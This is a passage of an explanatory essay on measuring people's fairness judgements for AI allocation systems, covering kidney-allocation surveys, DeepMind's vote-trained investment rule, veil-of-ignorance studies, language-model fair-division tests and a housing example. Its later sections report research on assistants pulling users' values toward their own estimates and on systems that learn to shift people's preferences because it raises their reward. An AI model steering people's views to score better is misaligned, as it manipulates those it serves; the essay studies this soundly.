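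If hard cases are the reason, people should often decline to choose when allowed to. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave 62 people fifteen kidney questions with the option of flipping a coin, and another 60 people the same questions without it. The first group chose the coin for 275 of its 930 answers. If people chose the coin because they thought the two patients equally deserving, similar people in the second group would have split evenly, and about 77 per cent of that group's answers would have gone to the more popular patients. The actual figure was 83 per cent, so many people who would rather flip a coin apparently lean towards one patient if they have to choose.

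People who are forced to choose between two patients may have only a weak preference. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker when they had to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when that was an option. A model trained only on the forced choices will treat one extra drink a week as a strong reason to refuse someone a kidney.

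A developer should let people decline to choose and record that as an answer. It would also help to ask people why they declined, because their reasons seem to differ. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues compared several models of indecision for the 106 people who had chosen to flip a coin at least once. A model in which people are undecided when the patients' scores are close fitted 29 of them best, and one in which they are undecided when both patients have strong claims fitted 22 best. The standard logistic model fitted only five best. Each model had only 20 answers per person to learn from, so the classification of any one individual is rough.

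An automated system can also easily lose people's indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found that 17 per cent of human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of answers from eight language models, including GPT-4o. Boerstler and colleagues point out that even when a respondent is truly indifferent between two patients, the patients still care which of them is chosen.

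### Opinions formed during the survey

Some respondents may have no settled weights until they take a survey. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about kidney allocation. Four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. One had said a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six of the 20 were unsure about some of their judgements.

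Researchers can test whether people already have a firm ranking by changing the procedure while keeping the moral question the same, since anyone with a firm ranking would report it either way. In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's ranking of two actions could reverse when the researchers changed how they asked for it (*Moral preference reversals*). The dilemmas involved sacrificing some people to save others, so the size of the effect may be different for kidney allocation.

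Another test is to give people a false description of their own values. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told some respondents that a test by "expert psychologists" showed they cared more about patients' life expectancy than about their dependents, though the message was random. These respondents chose the patient with the longer life expectancy in 60 per cent of pairs, compared with 40 per cent among people who received no message. When the same message supposedly came from an AI system, the figure was 45 per cent, and the difference from 40 per cent could be due to chance. Messages about dependents had no clear effect from either source.

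In an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues, people got the message only after making ten choices, and their next ten were almost the same as before. Perhaps they had already worked out a rule, so being told what they valued made little difference. But that experiment also used simpler pairs and a vaguer message, so the timing may not explain the result.

If people form their opinions as they answer, their later answers should be the better guide, and a developer could let them practise and discuss some cases before recording anything. But fatigue can change answers in similar ways. In the repeated survey by Keswani and colleagues, the participants with the most stable answers relied increasingly on a single feature over the sessions. They may have discovered what mattered most to them, in which case the developer should trust the last session, or they may have got bored and stopped reading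 the rest, in which case she should trust the first. Their choices fit both explanations, so the developer has to ask people for their reasons or check whether the other features regain their importance in shorter sessions.

Sometimes a person's values appear to change between surveys only because the model represents them poorly. Half of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other rules that a fixed weight per unit can't represent. One cared whether a patient had any dependents, but not whether there were one or two. If most of her pairs in one session compare a patient with no children to a patient with one, the model will give dependents a large weight. If most pairs in the next session compare a patient with one child to a patient with two, the weight will be close to zero, although she applied the same rule in both. A developer should rule this out before concluding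 that anyone's values have changed, for example by adding a separate term for having any dependents.

### Changes of mind

The usual measure of stability can't identify people who have changed their minds. A woman who chooses A in the first five sessions and B in the last five scores 50 per cent, the lowest possible score, and so does a woman who alternates between A and B. Only the order of their answers distinguishes them. Someone answering by coin toss would produce a single switch exactly halfway through in only about one of every 500 sets of ten answers. A data set that keeps the totals but not the dates therefore can't distinguish a change of mind from noise.

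A lasting switch counts as a considered change only if she has a reason for it. If the woman says she stopped favouring parents because it is unfair to childless patients, she should also stop favouring parents in pairs she hasn't seen before, and she should stand by her new answer when shown the old one. If she does both, a developer has good grounds to drop her earlier answers. Averaging them with the later ones makes sense for slips, but here it would produce the useless weight of 0 from the first example.

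Changes of this kind may be uncommon over short periods. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same sacrificial dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20 per cent of participants reversed their verdict. A summary of the study, also called *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (2022), reports that the researchers tested three possible explanations for the changes and found no evidence for any of them. One was that such dilemmas are unusually hard, but judgements about them were about as stable as answers to other questionnaires on morality. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, likewise found that the changes were not easily explained by people revising their views in the light of reasons.

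Deciding whether a changed answer is noise or a change in moral view is partly a moral judgement. Suppose a respondent stops penalising heavy drinkers the week after her brother enters a clinic. She may have learned something about addiction that she had not considered, or she may be too upset to think about the other patient. Her answers would be the same in both cases, so a developer who keeps or discards them is judging which experiences ought to affect a person's view of what is fair.

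### Whether norms or power caused the changes

These surveys count against only the strict form of the claim that preferences are stable over time. Even on the pairs where answers varied most, people gave their usual answer at least about 80 per cent of the time. The participants were mostly American members of the public who judged imaginary patients and had nothing at stake, so doctors or people waiting for a transplant might be either more consistent or less.

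The surveys provide no evidence that society caused the changes, and socially learned preferences can last for life. In the 2024 surveys, the most stable answers were those on which nearly all respondents agreed. A strong norm would produce this pattern, but people could also have agreed without one, because in most of those pairs one patient had the better claim on nearly every feature.

Of the kidney studies, only the experiments by Chan and colleagues varied what respondents heard from others, and those messages were about the respondent's own values. Unlike the traffic light experiment by Gächter and colleagues, none of the kidney studies told people what others had chosen or approved of. The result for the "expert psychologists" suggests that some people defer to an authority even about what they care about, but it could also mean that they regarded a psychologist's test as good evidence.

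A survey could test directly for the influence of norms. Between two sessions, the researcher would truthfully tell a random half of the respondents that most people in an earlier survey had favoured the patient who had waited longest, and tell the other half nothing. To test for the influence of power, she could let a random half answer anonymously, as the council could in Millbrook. Both tests need a comparison group that answers again under the same conditions, because up to a fifth of answers to a hard question may differ from a person's usual answer even without a message.

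## Tests of AI systems that divide resources among people

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained a system on the behaviour of people who, unlike the respondents in the kidney surveys, were sharing real money. The players divided the proceeds of a joint investment, and the researchers looked for a rule for doing so that most players would vote for. This was an early experiment with small neural networks, but any developer who puts allocation rules to a vote also has to work out whether people voted for a rule because they thought it was fair or because it paid them well.

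### The investment game

Each group has four players. One player, chosen at random at the start, receives 10 coins in every round. The other three each receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Each player keeps some of her coins and puts the rest into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent. A rule then divides the fund among the four.

Koster and colleagues started with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone the same share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what she put in. The liberal egalitarian rule holds people responsible for their choices but not for their starting position, so it divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of her coins each player put in. Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and each of the others puts in all 4 of hers. The fund grows to 27.2 coins.

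| Rule | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. The strict egalitarian rule turns the game into a public-goods game, in which a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she contributes. Contributions under this rule fell over the rounds. The libertarian rule rewards contributions but preserves the inequality the players started with. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in the example ends the round with 8.9 coins but would have had 10 if she had contributed nothing. If she stops contributing, the poorer players have much less to share.

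### Training a rule to win votes

To search for a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a program in whatever direction raises its score. They worked in four steps:

1. They recorded roughly 4,000 people playing under various rules, and trained neural networks to imitate how much a person contributes after seeing what everyone put in and received.
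2. They gave each simulated player a vote. Her probability of choosing one rule over another depended only on how much each had paid her, divided by her endowment.
3. They trained another network to divide the fund. It received each player's coins and contribution in the current round, and its score was the number of simulated votes it won against the liberal egalitarian rule, the winner of an earlier simulated tournament.
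4. They had new groups of people play ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then vote. The share of votes for a rule was the probability that the group would play under it again for money, so nobody could gain by voting against her preference.

The learned rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to a player who puts in less than about half of her coins. It won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and about 54 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule. The table breaks these votes down by endowment.

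| Coins per round | Votes for learned rule against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |

In the most unequal groups, the learned rule lost to the liberal egalitarian one by 162 votes to 210. Koster and colleagues combine these groups with the next most unequal ones, where the learned rule narrowly won, and report no reliable difference between the two rules. So the learned rule's advantage over the best existing rule comes mostly from groups in which players started equal or fairly equal.

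Koster and colleagues also trained a rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. Of all voters, 57 per cent preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. When everyone had 10 coins, the two rules were about equally popular.

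### What the votes measured

The simulated voters had no sense of fairness. The more a rule paid a voter relative to her endowment, the more likely she was to vote for it. Dividing by the endowment makes an extra coin affect a poorer player's vote more strongly, although it doesn't change which rule pays her better, because her endowment is fixed. When two rules are nearly tied, an extra coin affects the vote of a player with 4 coins two and a half times as much as that of a player with 10. The training target therefore favoured poorer players, even apart from there being three of them.

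Koster and colleagues chose this target because it had predicted people's votes in pilot games. It also predicted votes in the main experiments, for every rival rule tested. After voting, players said which rule they thought was fairer, which would encourage collaboration and which would leave them personally better off. Their answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor of their vote, though the other answers helped. A majority vote for a rule in this game is therefore mainly evidence that the rule paid most voters well.

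This weakens one of Koster and colleagues' conclusions, that people in such dilemmas prefer rules that penalise free riders. The learned rule penalises free riders because doing so raised the simulated players' contributions and payouts, not because the simulated voters disapproved of free riding. The real voters may have disapproved of it, but they also earned more when others contributed, so either motive could explain their votes.

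Players may still have brought some norms with them. Many people would say that someone who gives all of the little she has deserves more credit than someone who gives half of a lot. However, when Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players to divide the fund by hand and paid them £2 for every vote they won, these referees did not apply that norm consistently. They gave poorer players too little for contributing most of their coins, and 63 per cent of voters preferred the learned rule. The referees had only a few practice games, so they may have had the right norm but lacked the skill to win votes with it.

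Norms could also have formed during play. Everyone first played ten rounds in which the fund was split equally, and later screens showed an equal split as the "original" earnings before the referee changed them. A player who received less than an equal share may have felt the referee had taken something from her. Krupka and Weber found that people judge taking more harshly than not giving, so a screen that started from each player's own contribution might have made the libertarian rule more popular.

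A researcher could separate these explanations by asking newcomers and experienced players to rate how appropriate each rule is. If both groups gave the same ratings, players would probably have brought the norm with them. If only experienced players approved of the learned rule, they would have come to approve of it during the game. The researcher could also let players earn their unequal endowments, as List did in one of his dictator games. If people vote only for higher payouts, earning the endowments should not change their votes as long as both rules pay them the same as before. A norm that protects earned money would shift votes towards the libertarian rule.

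All the players came from the United Kingdom and the United States. The result might hold in a country where people accept more inequality from luck, because the votes depended so much on payouts. But it would change if rich players there stopped contributing sooner when they got little back. The result also depends on the numbers of rich and poor players, because the method can favour a majority at a minority's expense, as Koster and colleagues acknowledge. In their unequal groups, the majority was always poor, so policies that won votes mostly helped the disadvantaged too.

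### From votes to total earnings

Later work has changed both the game and what the system is trained to achieve. *HCMD-zero* (2022) presents a more general way to learn rules from people's votes, without assuming that participants are rational or that the designer already has a good rule to start from. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, review similar uses of machine learning in auctions and taxation. In the main follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) dropped the vote and trained a planner to maximise the total amount that players take home.

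In this game, the planner hands out resources from a shared pool of at most 200 units. Each of the four players decides how much to keep and how much to return, and the returned amount grows by 40 per cent. If the pool runs out, the game ends. When the planner gave everyone an equal share, only 5 per cent of groups still had a pool after 40 rounds. When it gave shares in proportion to what players had just returned, 60 per cent of groups still had one. But none of those groups still had all four players taking part, because a player who returned nothing once received nothing from then on.

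The trained planner excluded such players for a few rounds and then made them a generous offer. With this planner, 65 per cent of groups kept the pool going, and in just over half of those all four players were still active. Players earned about 150 per cent more than under proportional shares, and inequality was much lower.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the planner. It divides a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned, where

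w = (pool / 200)²².

About 10 per cent of the pool is divided equally when it holds 180 units, and about 57 per cent when it holds 195. In a comparison with 80 groups per rule, players earned more in total under a retrained planner, but they preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer.

This result suggests that people don't judge a rule only by how much it pays, but it has at least two possible explanations. The simple rule produced less inequality, and the instructions explained how it worked, whereas players under the planner were told only that it aimed to maximise everyone's earnings. A test of whether players valued equality or the explanation would have to describe both rules in similar detail. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which each person is also a local pool of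 resources for others.

### Choosing a principle before knowing one's position

People who know whether they are rich or poor can vote for the rule that suits them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants recruited in the United Kingdom.

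Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant also chose a principle for an AI assistant that could help the group. The assistant would either maximize the total harvest, which meant helping people with dense fields, or help the most disadvantaged. Some participants knew their field when they chose, while the others learned it afterwards.

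Not knowing their position made people more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst-off in four of the five studies. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing it were 2.6 times as high among people who didn't know their position. If half of those who knew had chosen it, 72 per cent of those who didn't know would have. The effect was similar in the third study, in which people moved a figure around a screen and harvested trees in real time.

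Weidinger and colleagues then gave everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle in another, hypothetical round. The most informative answers come from people whose principle had helped them in the first round but would now help someone else. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent of those who had chosen it knowing their position. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest were no more likely to keep that principle if they had chosen it behind the veil (29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent).

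The gap between 66 and 30 per cent could arise even if the veil didn't change what people value. Someone who knows she has a sparse field may choose to help the worst-off because she is one of them, and she loses that reason when she gets a dense field. Nobody behind the veil can choose for that reason, so fewer people there will have picked the principle out of self-interest. A developer would still get more lasting answers from behind the veil, but possibly only because it removes this one motive.

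Weidinger and colleagues think the veil also makes people reason about fairness. Participants behind it mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices, and in the first study these mentions predicted choices far better than risk attitudes or politics did. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that people who knew their position talked more about personal benefit. But people gave these explanations after choosing, and those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged may have mentioned fairness only because it was an obvious way to describe that choice.

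Two variations suggest that people may have been following a familiar norm. In one study with 253 participants, Weidinger and colleagues truthfully told people that the other group members were computer programs. Participants behind the veil were still more likely to help the worst-off, although there were no other people to be fair to. Binmore would expect this if people apply everyday habits without much thought, though some may have been protecting themselves in case they got a sparse field. In another study, with 235 participants, the options were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", with charts of who would get what, and the veil had no clear effect on choices. Participants could still see the outcomes, so the word "disadvantaged" may have helped bring a norm to mind when it was used. A study of this size could also have missed a moderate effect.

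Another limitation of the tree game is that it offered only two principles. In an earlier experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) adapts for groups of AI agents, 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income. Weidinger and colleagues note that this line of research found support for a compromise that guarantees a minimum and then maximises the total. In the tree game, someone who favoured that compromise would have had to choose between prioritising the worst-off and maximising the total, so choosing the first doesn't show that she gives the worst-off absolute priority.

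### Asking language models for a fair division

A developer can also skip the elicitation and ask a general language model to divide things fairly. The answer is hard to evaluate because fairness has several formal definitions that often conflict. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, use three:

- An allocation is equitable if the gap between the best-off and worst-off person is as small as possible, measured by how much each values her own share.
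- It is envy-free if nobody values another person's share more than her own.
- It is maximin if the worst-off person does as well as possible.

In one example, Ann values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann / Ben | What the allocation achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third good | First good | 35 / 35 | Equitable |
| First good | Second good | 45 / 40 | Envy-free |
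| First good | Second and third goods | 45 / 65 | Maximin |
| First and third goods | Second good | 80 / 40 | Highest total value |

The equitable allocation discards the good Ben values most and leaves both people worse off than the envy-free allocation does. A person who chooses it must care a great deal about equality.

Hosseini and Khanna tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire study by Herreiner and Puppe. They asked each model for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem. People in the original study often chose equitable allocations, but the models rarely did unless the allocation was also envy-free. Some problems included money that could make up for an unequal division of goods, but only GPT-4o made much use of it to reduce inequality.

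When Hosseini and Khanna offered the models a menu of allocations, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their answers and consistently chose the equitable one. Their earlier answers may therefore have resulted from a limited search rather than a different standard of fairness. Claude, for instance, tended to give each person one highly valued item and discard the rest if necessary. This is an easy way to avoid envy, but it could miss an equitable allocation that requires comparing many combinations. For problems with more goods, several models often gave answers that met none of the criteria.

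A menu can itself influence the result, since people's choices also depend on which options they see. The comparison with people is only approximate, because the original respondents answered all ten problems in one questionnaire, while each prompt to a model contained only one. A developer could have an ordinary algorithm list the possible allocations and use the model only to choose among them, but would then have to check how the model's choice depends on the list.

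### Matching models with individual people

In *Fair Like Us?* (September 2026), Han, Hosseini and colleagues compared models with people more closely. They used data from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who had each judged ten divisions of pirate treasure from the point of view of one of four pirates. Han and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in the same order, including the earlier answers, and got about 1,500 answers from each.

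In one example, a pirate values all ten items at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket, which are worth $73 to her. Her share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. The division is not envy-free if another pirate has the diamond, the stone bust and the radio, because the first pirate values those at $101, more than her own share.

Exact fairness is often impossible when items can't be split, so the study also includes weaker standards. "Envy-free up to one good" means that her envy would vanish if she ignored one item in the other pirate's share. Without the $38 diamond, his share is worth $63 to her, so her share passes this test when compared with his. Her "maximin share," here $55, is the most she could guarantee herself if she sorted everything into four piles and got the worst one. "Proportional up to one good" means that one more item would bring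 her share to at least $59. Even the $30 jacket alone would pass, since adding the $43 trophy would bring it to $73.

The models gave the same yes-or-no answer as the person they were matched with 55 to 67 per cent of the time. The small open model Phi-4 did best, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model, scored 61 per cent. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also agreed with one another. The highest possible score is below 100 per cent because people disagreed about some of the shares.

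Most models were stricter than people. People accepted about half of the shares that met only one of the weaker standards, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Greater reasoning ability did not bring the models closer to people. Similarly, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that letting models reason before choosing between gambles made them maximise expected winnings more consistently than people do. They did not test how models divide resources, so the effect of reasoning is only a possible explanation for the strictness.

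How much a model appears to differ from people depends heavily on the question asked. Han and colleagues asked some participants whether their share was acceptable. They asked others whether they would keep their share or swap with another pirate, and counted keeping it as judging it fair.

| | Found their share acceptable | Kept their share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
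| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

GPT-5.6-Terra is 43 percentage points stricter than people on the first question and 5 points stricter on the second. A developer who tested it with only one of these questions could conclude that it was far too demanding or about right, depending on the question. The two questions also measure different things, because someone can think her share is fair and still want a better one. The 31 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many people thought their share was fair.

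The swaps give some evidence about motives. When a swap would have benefited both pirates, people made one less than half the time, while every model made one more than 80 per cent of the time. Most models never made a swap that left them worse off and the other pirate better off, but a substantial fraction of people did. Some of these people were probably being generous, though others may have misread the numbers.

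Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models, using another model to label the standard each answer relied on. The models usually compared a share with a proportional or envy-free one when asked whether it was acceptable. When asked about a swap, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer, but the pattern matches the answers well enough that a developer should test a model with the exact question it will answer in use.

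The models' answers changed little when Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings or refugees, and the treasure with disaster relief. But the human answers came from the pirate version. People might well apply a different norm to refugees' supplies, under which need matters more than equal shares. None of the formal criteria accounts for need.

Training on the human answers didn't solve the problem. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4, its answers to the question about acceptability matched people's more often, but mainly because it repeated the most common answer whether or not the division was fair. Gemma 3, another small open model, became much worse at matching people's decisions about swaps. Han and colleagues think the data set is too small, which is plausible with only 150 people.

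Even the ranking of the models could change with a different population. If 73 per cent of people in one country accept a certain kind of share, a model that always rejects it will match the other 27 per cent. In a country where only 30 per cent accept it, the same model will match 70 per cent. GPT-5.6-Terra could therefore overtake Phi-4 if the 150 people came from somewhere with stricter norms.

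## Ways to model socially formed fairness in an allocation system

A developer who matches software to what 150 people call fair must still decide what the software should do when their views depend on the situation or change over time. Suppose a city wants software to recommend who gets each of the 100 subsidised flats it has to fill each year. Far more households want a flat than can get one. Some applicants live in homeless shelters. Others have spent years on the waiting list and live in homes that are overcrowded or too expensive. In a survey, residents say on average that 50 of the 100 flats should go to people in shelters.

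The developer could use residents' views in at least four ways.

| Design | What she must measure | What she assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility function | Residents' choices between applicants, once | The weights still apply in later years and other circumstances | Circumstances or views change and nobody notices |
| Utility function with measured norms | How appropriate residents consider each rule in each setting | Residents share a norm that a survey can capture | The system follows an unjust norm, or averages away a disagreement |
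| Model of changing preferences | Residents' views over time, and how they would have changed without the system | She can say which changes should count | The system gains by changing residents' views |
| Agreed standards for the system's role | What the people affected can accept, and why | They can negotiate on fair terms | Organised groups dominate, or nobody agrees |

### Fitting a function once or measuring the norm each time

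The developer fits a fixed function by estimating weights from residents' choices, as in the kidney surveys. Suppose an applicant gets 2 points for each year on the list, 3 for each child and 10 for living in a shelter. A family with two children that has waited six years scores 18, and a single person in a shelter who has waited one year scores 12.

These weights may work well until a flood destroys 300 houses. The shelters then fill with homeowners who have insurance and will move back in three months, and the function gives each of them the same 10 points as someone who has nowhere to go. The developer applied residents' answers about ordinary years to a flood, and residents never said they wanted this result.

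With a norm-dependent function, she would use Krupka and Weber's method to have residents rate each possible rule twice, once for an ordinary year and once for a flood. Suppose the city can follow the waiting list strictly, which leaves some flats empty while officials check documents, or give each flat to the first eligible household that is ready to move. The strict list houses 96 households a year, and the quicker rule houses 100. Each rule's score is the number of households housed plus γ times its rating. With invented ratings and a γ of 10, the scores are as follows:

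| Rule | Rating, ordinary year | Score | Rating, after a flood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict list | 0.7 | 103 | −0.2 | 94 |
| First household ready | 0.1 | 101 | 0.6 | 106 |

The system follows the list in an ordinary year and switches to the quicker rule after a flood. But if γ is 5, the quicker rule scores higher in an ordinary year too, by 100.5 to 99.5. In Krupka and Weber's experiments, γ was an amount of money, but here it is the number of households the city would leave without a flat to gain one more point of approval. The city can't get that number from the ratings, so it has to choose and defend one.

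To avoid paying for new surveys, the developer might infer the norm from past allocations. Edelman and colleagues describe software that learns norms by looking for collective behaviour that people's individual desires don't explain. But they insist that a common practice isn't necessarily a norm. They would want evidence, for example, that the community accepts the rule, that it helps people cooperate or that it came from a legitimate process. Suppose the city gave only 40 flats to people in shelters in past years because it had too few staff to process their applications. A system that learned from those records would mistake the effect of a staff shortage for the residents' idea of fairness.

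### When practice changes the norm

Suppose the city makes this mistake, and the system gives 40 flats a year to people in shelters while residents think 50 is right. Residents see what the city does and gradually get used to it. If their view moves a fifth of the way towards practice each year, the share they accept falls from 50 to 48, then to 46.4 and 45.1. After t years it is

accepted share = 40 + 10 × 0.8ᵗ.

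The gap between what the system does and what residents accept has almost halved in three years, from 10 flats to 5.1. An official comparing the surveys would conclude that the system matched public opinion better every year, although the system had not changed.

Retraining can make the loss permanent. If the city resets the system to the latest survey after three years, the system will give people in shelters 45.1 flats a year on average, which is exactly what residents now accept. Both numbers then stay the same, and people in shelters keep getting about five fewer flats a year because of an old staff shortage. Retraining sooner would have made the loss smaller.

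The rate of a fifth is invented. Gächter and colleagues' traffic-light experiment suggests that practice can affect norms, but nobody knows how fast it would do so in a housing programme. The city could find out by introducing the system in a randomly chosen half of its districts and surveying residents in all of them. If residents of the districts without the system still say 50, the system probably caused the fall. Residents with the system might also have learned something, for instance that many people in shelters do better in supported housing than in ordinary flats, so the survey should ask for their reasons. It should also repeat some questions within a few weeks, because individual answers to hard cases vary anyway.

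### A model of value lock-in

Value lock-in occurs when people's values stay close to where they were although their circumstances have changed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled how this could happen in a population where everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their model contains the user's values (V), the assistant's estimate of those values (M) and the values that would serve the user best in current conditions (E). Leaving out the influence of friends and random variation, it has two equations:

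change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

The user moves towards E at a rate w as she learns from experience. The assistant updates its estimate of her at a rate λ and pulls her towards that estimate, which is always somewhat out of date, at a rate α. "Influence" would be a clearer name for α, which Tomašev and colleagues call "alignment strength" because they assume that people trust an assistant more, and so let it influence them more, when it keeps closely to its estimate of them.

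If conditions change at a steady pace, the user eventually follows them with a constant delay, which works out as

delay = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ).

In the simulations, w is normally 0.05 and both α and λ are 0.1, so she is 40 steps behind. She would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's influence and 100 behind if α were 0.4. If the assistant also learned four times as fast, the delay would return to 40 steps. The model therefore predicts lock-in when an assistant has a lot of influence but learns slowly.

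The assistant's estimate is 1/λ steps behind the user, or 10 steps in the standard case, however much influence the assistant has. A developer who checks only whether assistants match their users will get the same result when the users are 20 steps behind and when they are 100 steps behind. In a related danger that Tomašev and colleagues call the "trust trap", people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

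They also simulate sudden changes in E. Recovery takes much longer when α is above about 0.25 and λ is below 0.1. They prove that the effect of a single shock always fades in their basic model, so lock-in after one shock is a long delay in this model. Their description of a strongly influenced population as trapped, based on one simulation of 150 steps, is therefore too strong for the basic model. Their equations imply that the slowest part of the gap halves every 14 steps without influence, every 32 steps if α is 0.1, and every 89 steps if α is 0.5.

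The housing system can make a norm permanent because residents in the example learn only from what the city does. Suppose they also see how many people are in shelters, and this moves the share they accept a tenth of the way back towards 50 each year. If the system stays at 40, the share they accept settles at 43.3. If the city also keeps updating the system from surveys, both the system and the accepted share eventually return to 50. So the city can limit the damage by giving residents information from outside its own allocations, such as how many families each shelter turned away.

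In an extension of the model, institutions also adapt to people's values, so users who change slowly slow the institutions down, which gives users less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from conditions, and assistants have no influence, society changes at half the speed of the outside pressures. This fraction falls to a third with the standard α and λ, and to a sixth with an α of 0.4.

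Another extension applies to a supplier that sells the same system to many cities. If developers build fixed values into every assistant, all users move towards those values even if they never meet. Suppose residents of one city would give 60 flats to people in shelters, residents of another would give 40, and the supplier's default is 50. If the default influences residents as strongly as local conditions do, the cities end up at 55 and 45.

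As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that assistants reduce their influence and learn faster when a user has fallen behind. This works in the simulation because E is given. A real developer doesn't know E and, as they acknowledge, would need indirect signals. A city likewise has to survey people because it doesn't know the right share for people in shelters.

### What the simulation can't establish

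The model's main result, that more influence makes people worse off in a changing world, follows from its assumptions. Utility depends on how close people and their assistants are to E, and influence slows both down. If E moves in a harmful direction, slowing people down may protect them. For example, if a campaign persuaded most residents that refugees should get no flats, a system anchored to last year's values would resist the change, and in the model this would count as maladaptation. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't distinguish adaptive change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections.

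The simulation also doesn't show how large α is in real life. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that AI systems can influence people, but it is little evidence about the influence of a housing office that most residents deal with once in ten years. The basic model also gives everyone the same susceptibility and the same kind of assistant. No one in it is born or dies, so it can't represent a norm that changes because a new generation grows up with it. Tomašev and colleagues present such simulations as a way to decide what to study in real populations, not as a replacement for studying them.

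### Whose preferences should count

In Tomašev and colleagues' work, assistants influence people as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can also learn to influence people because doing so raises its score. Developers usually train a system to maximise a single reward function, which scores each action. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the score depends on the person's state of mind, including her preferences and beliefs, and the system's actions can change that state. The developer therefore has to decide which state of mind to use when scoring an action.

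They mostly discuss one person at a time but suggest extending the model to a group's changing norms. In the housing programme, suppose filling flats from the waiting list is quicker, so the system earns 6 extra points a year by giving people in shelters 40 flats instead of 50. It loses a point for each flat below the number residents currently accept. In the first year it loses 10 points and gains 6. But residents get used to the lower number, and by the fourth year it loses only 5.1. Over six years, giving 40 flats scores 0.9 points less than giving 50, and over seven years it scores 2.5 points more. A system trained to maximise its score over seven years would therefore give 40 flats and benefit from the change in residents' views, even though nobody had asked it to change them.

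Making the system plan less far ahead would help here, but not everywhere. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that shows clickbait because it plans only one step ahead and doesn't account for the later loss of trust. They compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count and find that each can go wrong.

| Preferences that score the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
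| Those people hold at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they hold at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those they held at the start | People may have good reasons to change their minds |
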